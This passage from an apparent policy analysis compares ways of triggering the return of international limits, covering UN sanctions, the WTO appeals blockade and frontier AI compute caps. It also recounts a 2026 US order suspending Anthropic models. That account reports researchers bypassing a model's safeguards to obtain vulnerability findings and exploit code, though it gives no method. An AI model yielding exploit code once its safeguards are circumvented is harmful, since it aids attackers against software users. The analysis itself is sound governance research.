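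Bildt's position helps explain why he did not go further. He could formally act alone, but he depended on Western governments, which disagreed about how hard to push, and he had to keep working with the people he would have been punishing. The military commander had even less freedom, because his report had to go through "the appropriate political authorities". Sanctions would also have hit Serbia, whose president, Slobodan Milošević, seemed best able to make Karadžić leave. The Christian Science Monitor's *This Is No Time for Routine Diplomacy in Bosnia* complained that a deadline had passed with no sign of sanctions.

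The trigger was also about to disappear. The Council had promised to end the sanctions ten days after free elections in Bosnia, provided that Bosnian Serb forces had kept out of the agreed zones. The elections took place on 14 September, and the Council unanimously ended the sanctions on 1 October. After that, it committed only to consider new measures if a party failed to comply, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides on Immediate Termination of All Sanctions* (1996), so any new sanctions would need an ordinary vote. The Council passed new sanctions that way in March 1998, when it imposed an arms embargo on Yugoslavia over the conflict in Kosovo.

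### How one member disabled the WTO's appeals

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade adopted rulings by consensus. They reversed the rule when they created the WTO, which adopts a panel's ruling unless every member at the meeting agrees to reject it. Since the winner can refuse to reject it, a ruling can survive even if the other 165 members oppose it. The same rule applies to appeal decisions and to permission for a winner to retaliate with tariffs if the loser does not comply.

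WTO members have started more than 600 disputes under the system and have never agreed to reject a ruling. In October 2019 the WTO authorised the United States to impose countermeasures on up to $7.5 billion of trade a year with the EU over subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus. The EU could not have blocked this decision by itself.

Appointments to the Appellate Body, which heard the appeals, still required ordinary consensus, so any WTO government could stop one by objecting. The body's seven members served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each case. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it disagreed with decisions he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked all new appointments.

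The Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals without a vote to abolish it, because its members' terms ran out. It was down to three members by October 2018. Two of their terms ended on 10 December 2019, and the one remaining member could not hear a new appeal alone. The last term ended in November 2020, and the body has been empty since.

This also disabled the reversed vote on many panel rulings, because the WTO cannot adopt a ruling until any appeal is complete. A government that loses can appeal to a body with no members, and the ruling never comes up for adoption. In December 2022 panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States appealed the following month. India and Indonesia have also used the American blockade to keep rulings against them from being adopted.

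The United States argued that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers, for instance by missing its 90-day deadline, treating earlier decisions as binding precedents and creating obligations that governments had never accepted. Other members shared some of these concerns but wanted to deal with them without stopping appeals.

The American complaint has some force, because the reversed vote left governments with little control over the judges. Rejecting a bad ruling required the winner's consent, and changing the underlying rules normally required everyone's. Appointments were one of the few decisions that a dissatisfied member could still block, so the reversed vote gave opponents a reason to block them. Russia and China did something similar in September 2026, when they vetoed the renewal of the expert panel on Iran.

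The WTO's founding agreement generally allows a vote when members cannot reach consensus, but its dispute rules require consensus for appointments. Some trade lawyers suggested using the general voting power anyway. Members never tried it, probably because outvoting the United States could have driven it out of the organisation. Instead, they kept proposing to start the selection of new judges. By early 2025, 130 members supported the proposal, and the United States had blocked it more than eighty times. Ministers had agreed in 2022 to aim for a fully working dispute system by 2024, but missed that target.

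In 2020 the EU, China, Canada and others set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, in which participants agree in advance to take appeals to arbitrators. More than fifty WTO members had joined by mid-2025, counting the EU's member states, and in July that year the arbitrators decided a patent dispute between the EU and China. The arrangement applies only between governments that have joined, and the United States, India and Indonesia have not, so it doesn't help a country that wins a ruling against one of them.

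Governments also started fewer disputes, with five in 2020 compared with nearly forty in 2018, though American tariffs had raised the 2018 figure and the pandemic probably lowered the 2020 one. Panels still hear cases, and some losing governments comply or settle. But before filing a complaint, a government now has to consider whether its opponent will appeal to the empty Appellate Body.

### Why some triggers go unused

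A state that uses a trigger can lose much more by doing so than the other states that benefit. Suppose that proof of a chemical weapons violation would be worth 100 units to all the convention's members together, including 10 to a threatened neighbour. If the neighbour demanded an inspection, it would lose 2 units through retaliation. With a 15% chance that inspectors find proof, the members can expect to gain 15 units in total, but the neighbour's share is only 1.5, so it does not ask. It would need at least a 20% chance of success to break even.

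Governments have more incentive to file a WTO complaint than to request a challenge inspection, because a complainant usually wants better treatment for its own exporters. Trade complaints are also so common that few governments treat one as a hostile act, whereas a first challenge inspection would be a major diplomatic event. The sanctions on Haiti hurt Haitians far more than the Security Council members that voted for them, which made the sanctions easier to restore but no more effective.

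Leaving the judgement to an official can spare governments from making an accusation, but the official must be independent enough to make one. The Secretary-General had a clear request from a united Council and reported within two days. Bildt had more formal power, since his report could restore sanctions without a vote, but he had to keep the peace process going and lacked the support of united governments. These are only two cases, and the Secretary-General might have hesitated too if the permanent members had disagreed about Haiti.

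WTO panel members face less of this pressure because they decide a particular case and do not have to negotiate with the losing government afterwards. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, independent inspectors also establish the facts, but only after a government has made an accusation. A rule that let the OPCW's own staff start a challenge inspection would spare governments from having to make the accusation, but it would also make the staff a target for political pressure, as Bildt was.

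A trigger also depends on later decisions that its opponents may be able to block. The Haiti embargo needed a separate vote on inspecting ships, which passed because nobody opposed it. The OPCW has permanent inspectors, so a hostile government cannot stop a challenge inspection by vetoing the appointment of a team. But punishing a violator would still take a decision by the OPCW's Executive Council, its full membership or the UN Security Council, where Russia repeatedly used its veto to protect Syria.

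The WTO could have protected its appeals process by keeping judges in office until members agreed on successors, or by adopting a panel's ruling if nobody was available to hear an appeal. Either rule would have made it much harder for one government to disable the system by withholding its consent. The United States could still have ignored the rulings or left the WTO, but it would have had to do so openly.

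## How the designs would work for frontier AI limits

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave up little when they restored the UN sanctions on Iran, because the sanctions mostly harmed Iran. A state that restores a frontier AI limit also binds its own developers. This changes which states would want to use a trigger, so rules copied from the Iran snapback could have quite different effects.

### Who gains when a limit returns

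A government deciding whether to restore a cap has to weigh the harm it would avoid (d), the advantage of slowing its rivals (r) and the loss to its own developers (c). Restoring the cap benefits it if d + r is greater than c. Suppose the country in second place would lose 40 units from its own pause and gain 60 from the leader's. It would gain 20 units overall even if there were no danger. The leader might lose 100 and gain only 5, so it would restore the cap only to avoid more than 95 units of harm. A country with no frontier developers would lose little beyond access to better models, and most members of a fifteen-state council would probably be in that position.

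The leader is therefore the state least likely to raise an alarm, although its developers would usually be the first to notice a dangerous ability. If it did raise one, other governments would have good reason to believe it, because the leader would lose so much by raising it, whereas an alarm from a close rival would be much weaker evidence.

Timing can reverse these incentives. If the leader finishes a large training run before anyone else, reimposing the old cap stops the others from catching up while the leader keeps its model. So the leader may have the most to lose from reimposition halfway through a run and the most to gain a month after finishing it.

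### What a restored limit leaves in place

Restored sanctions can cut off most future trade, but a restored training cap does nothing about models that developers have already trained, weights they have released or methods they have published. A cap restored at its old level would also be less strict than before, because developers could train more capable models with the same compute. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency cited earlier, a council restoring a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP after two years would have to set it at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to keep it equally strict.

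*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an opinion article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that AI governance can borrow thresholds and crisis channels from nuclear arms control but not its means of enforcement. Its main example is US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Within a year of the restrictions, a Chinese manufacturer was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone.

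This argument is stronger for models and methods than for the largest training runs, which still need tens of thousands of chips. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. A large data centre is one, but a published model isn't. A council could therefore hope to stop the next, larger run, but it would need a separate rule on the use of models trained while the cap was relaxed. That rule could work only while the weights stayed on the developers' own servers.

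### Four designs for one council

No council has used the following designs for an AI limit, so this comparison is hypothetical. Suppose ten of fifteen states have voted to raise the cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Each state has one vote and no veto, and abstentions do not count towards a threshold.

| Design | What brings the old cap back | When it applies | What the leading state needs to defeat it |
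|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 votes | At once | Seven other states that vote no or abstain |
| Snapback | Notice from one state | After 30 days, unless 10 states vote to keep the cap relaxed | Nine other states that vote with it |
| Temporary order | An official's order | At once, but it lapses after 30 days unless 8 states confirm it | Seven other states that vote no or abstain |
| Standing order | An official's order | At once, until 10 states vote to end it | Nine other states that vote with it |

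The temporary order resembles the emergency rule in the MIRI drafts. To continue after the first month, it needs eight votes, the same as an ordinary majority decision. A standing order remains in force if six members refuse to lift it, the same number needed to sustain a snapback. The official decides only whether to start the process.

#### False alarms and true ones

Suppose one state raises an alarm and the leading state denies it, leaving thirteen states to decide. If the alarm is true, each of the thirteen has a 60% chance of supporting the cap's return, since the leader's denial persuades some of them. If a rival invented the alarm to gain time, the chance is 30%.

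Under the majority vote, the state that raised the alarm needs seven of the thirteen to join it, and the cap returns after 77% of true alarms and 6% of false ones. Under the snapback, that state needs only five of the thirteen to withhold their votes, and the cap returns after 97% of true alarms and 35% of false ones.

The snapback restores the cap in about 20 more of every hundred true alarms, but also in 28 more of every hundred false ones. If true and false alarms are equally common, the snapback is better when missing a real danger does at least 1.4 times as much harm as restoring the cap needlessly. If there are nine false alarms for each true one, missing a real danger has to do about 13 times as much harm. The snapback would probably also lead to more false alarms, because one state can start it alone.

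Governments do not decide independently, and voting blocs make both designs worse. If six close rivals of the leader always vote together, they can bring the cap back under the snapback without convincing anyone else, whereas under the majority vote they would need two more votes. But a leader with seven dependent allies could block every majority vote, however good the evidence.

Putting an official in charge of the first step helps less than one might expect. If the official rejects half of false alarms and one fifth of true ones, a standing order would restore the cap after 17% of false alarms and 77% of true ones. It would catch no more real dangers than a majority vote and would restore the cap after nearly three times as many false alarms. Its remaining advantage is that it takes effect immediately.

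Under a temporary order, a false alarm imposes limits for only a month unless eight states confirm it, and a true alarm provides a month of protection even if the leader then wins the vote. That month is very useful if the council can test the model during it, but of little use if the leader refuses access until the order lapses.

#### Monitors that never start work

Opponents of a restriction may not need to defeat it if they can keep its monitors from working, as Russia and China did with the expert panel on Iran. Under a majority vote or a temporary order, a lack of monitors helps the leading state, because the other side has to persuade eight governments with less evidence.

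Under a snapback or a standing order, the leader has to persuade nine other governments, and a clean inspection report would be its best argument. It therefore has some reason to pay for inspectors. Rivals that want to slow it down may prefer that nobody can clear it, so the states that say they are most worried might leave the monitors of an AI agreement with a snapback short of money.

Under any of the four designs, a government that planned to break a restored cap in secret would prefer to have no inspectors. Without inspectors, the cap would mainly restrain the governments that chose to obey it, and they would soon wonder whether the others were obeying it too.

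#### A threat to leave

Suppose eight states want to reimpose the cap, and the leading state says it will leave the agreement if they succeed. Under the majority vote or the temporary order, the threat works if it persuades just one of the eight to abstain. Under the snapback or the standing order, the cap's seven opponents need three more governments to vote openly for relief.

The second pair of designs resists the threat to leave better but makes an actual departure more likely. If the leading state left, the remaining states would be holding back their own developers while their strongest competitor continued, and some would probably follow it out. No voting rule solves this problem, and what the leader would lose by leaving, such as access to chips made in other member states, matters more.

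A notice period would give the other states some time to respond. Finke proposes four months, but that is about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so a departing state could have new capacity ready on the day its obligations ended.

### Thirty days and the length of a training run

The Iran snapback took thirty days, and the emergency periods in the draft AI agreements would last just as long. A large training run could finish in that time. At half its peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty days. It would pass the old cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two days and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days. Newer chips would be faster.

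A developer that started such a run on the day of a snapback notice could therefore finish it about a week before the cap returned. The trained model would remain after that, unlike the contracts that companies could still sign with Iran during its thirty-day notice period, which would eventually end.

The council could close this gap by freezing large training runs as soon as a state gave notice. Every notice, honest or not, would then stop training for up to a month. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, idling 100,000 chips for a month would cost $144 million, so a rival might see giving notice as a cheap way to hurt a competitor.

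An official's order avoids the problem at first, but it may arise when the order ends. If a temporary order lapses, the developer can begin the same run the next day and finish it 53 days after the alarm.

Even the fastest data centre build took about four months, so a notice with a thirty-day clock could stop a new data centre well before anyone could train a model in it. Thirty-day clocks therefore suit limits on building new capacity much better than limits on using existing capacity. A council that inspected construction sites would also know months in advance that a larger training run was becoming possible.

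### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The United States imposed an emergency restriction on frontier AI in 2026, but it was a national measure and did not test a treaty. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The order restricted access to finished models and did not limit training.

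#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs an export licence for something it does. Just Security explains that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

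The legal authority for the letter was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The harder question was whether someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply has received an export. The user never gets the model's weights, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority was plausible because an answer might count as controlled technology if someone needed it to build, say, a cyber weapon. But he pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access,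 which suggests that many members doubted that existing law covered it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

#### How quickly it took effect

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). One user, Willison (2026), ran a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message a minute later, so his access ended a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

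Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. As Rozenshtein warned, this could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The speed depended on the weights being on servers that one company controlled, and on that company being subject to the law of the government giving the order. A treaty could not take either condition for granted. An international council would have to order a state, which would then have to order its own developer. The state might well refuse, and if the developer had published the weights, shutting down its servers would not stop others from running the model.

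#### Whether the alarm was justified

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called this a grave weakness. He said the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

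Anthropic called the finding narrow. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the suspension denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

These tests come from the company that wanted the order lifted, but they are specific enough for others to check. The letter gave no details of the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said there had been no review by other departments and that none was required.

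Amazon does not appear to have raised a false alarm for its own advantage. It is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little reason to invent a danger. But a sincere warning can still overstate how much a model adds to what attackers already have, and nobody outside the department had a chance to argue that this one did before the models went offline.

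#### How it ended

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that Commerce eased the order on 26 June for a list of American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce lifted the rest of the order on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

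Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls because Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

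One department could therefore impose the restriction, lift it and bring it back. In the council's terms, this was a standing order that no vote could end, though a court might have. The episode ended before a thirty-day clock would have run out, mostly because both sides wanted a quick settlement. The government wanted one partly because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry, a concern that a government restricting a foreign competitor would not have.

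Using the power once also made it more credible. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary testing scheme, Kessler answered that companies now knew what tools the government had. OpenAI had already limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so that power has not gained credibility through use.

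### Safeguards and what they cost

A rule requiring evidence with every alarm would have helped in June, when the most useful question was whether existing models could already do the same thing. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to score methods of bypassing safeguards. The first criterion, how far a method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, addresses that question. The others are how many kinds of attack the method helps with, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. A council could adapt the first criterion for alarms about new models, though it should be wary of a scale written by the companies it would judge.

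Rules that require evidence favour the state that holds it. A trailing country cannot test a leading country's unreleased model without permission, so the leading country could block a justified alarm by refusing access. The council could treat a refusal as grounds for restoring the cap, but that would give governments a reason to demand access in order to learn a competitor's secrets.

Requiring two states to give notice would prevent many false alarms. In the earlier example, where fourteen states each had a 5% chance of triggering a needless reimposition, it would cut the chance of a needless reimposition from 51% to 15%. But the rule would also miss some real dangers. If each state had a 20% chance of acting on a true warning, the chance of a trigger would fall from 96% to 80%. Two close allies might also act as one, so the rule would work better if the two states had to come from different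 regions or alliances. A leader with friends in every region could then make it very hard to find a second state willing to give notice.

The council could also limit repeat use, for example by suspending a state's right to trigger for a year after the others cancel its notice. Rivals could get around this by taking turns. Fourteen states using a thirty-day notice once each could keep the leader under threat for 420 days, so the limit would have to cover repeated notices about the same model, whoever sent them. However, a state might give a warning too early, lose the vote and then have no right to act when better evidence appeared. Cautious governments would save their one notice and perhaps wait too long.

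Monitors are the easiest part of the agreement to protect in advance. One proposal for the WTO's judges, keeping each in office until a successor arrives, would also suit AI inspectors. The agreement could also appoint inspectors before any limit is relaxed and fund them for as long as any limit might return. Governments would have less control over these inspectors, and the American campaign against the WTO's appeal judges shows how a member may react when it cannot replace officials it distrusts. Permanent inspectors would also learn a lot about the leading developers' methods, and some of that could leak to competitors.

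#### Training runs already under way

An agreement would have to specify what happens to a training run that starts legally but becomes illegal before it finishes. Letting every such run continue would be fair to developers who had followed the rules, but it would also reward developers who rushed to start one during the notice period.

The strictest option would be to order developers to stop training and delete the partly trained model, but deletion would be very hard to verify because a copy of the weights is easy to hide. A pause is more practical. The developer would save the model, stop training and resume if the council kept the cap relaxed. Its chips could work on something smaller in the meantime, which would recover some of the $144 million. If the paused model had already passed the old cap, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used it or continued its training elsewhere.

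The cut-off date matters as much as the choice between these rules. If the cut-off is the day of the notice, a run that began earlier can continue up to the old cap, and nobody gains by starting a larger run after that day. A state that knew a notice was coming could still warn its own developers to start early.

### Where Washington and Beijing stood in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding limit on frontier AI by late November 2026. On 19 November, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology had "bad elements" and needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed any form of "robust regulation", according to White House pool reports quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports the phrase as "globalist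 regulation". That wording would leave more room for American rules but even less for a treaty.

Xi Jinping was more favourable to cooperation. According to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump in September that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. At the November meeting he also called for wider use of AI in industry. Supporting safety talks does not commit China to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres or a vote it might lose.

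The two governments did agree on some smaller steps. In September they decided to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans to control major military decisions. None of these reports mentions a cap on training or a procedure for restoring one.

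Such steps are easier to agree on because each side benefits from them whatever the other does. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article makes this argument about crisis channels and human control of weapons. A training cap, by contrast, is worth accepting only if the rival accepts it too, and trust was limited. Days before the November meeting, the United States had moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in several other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).
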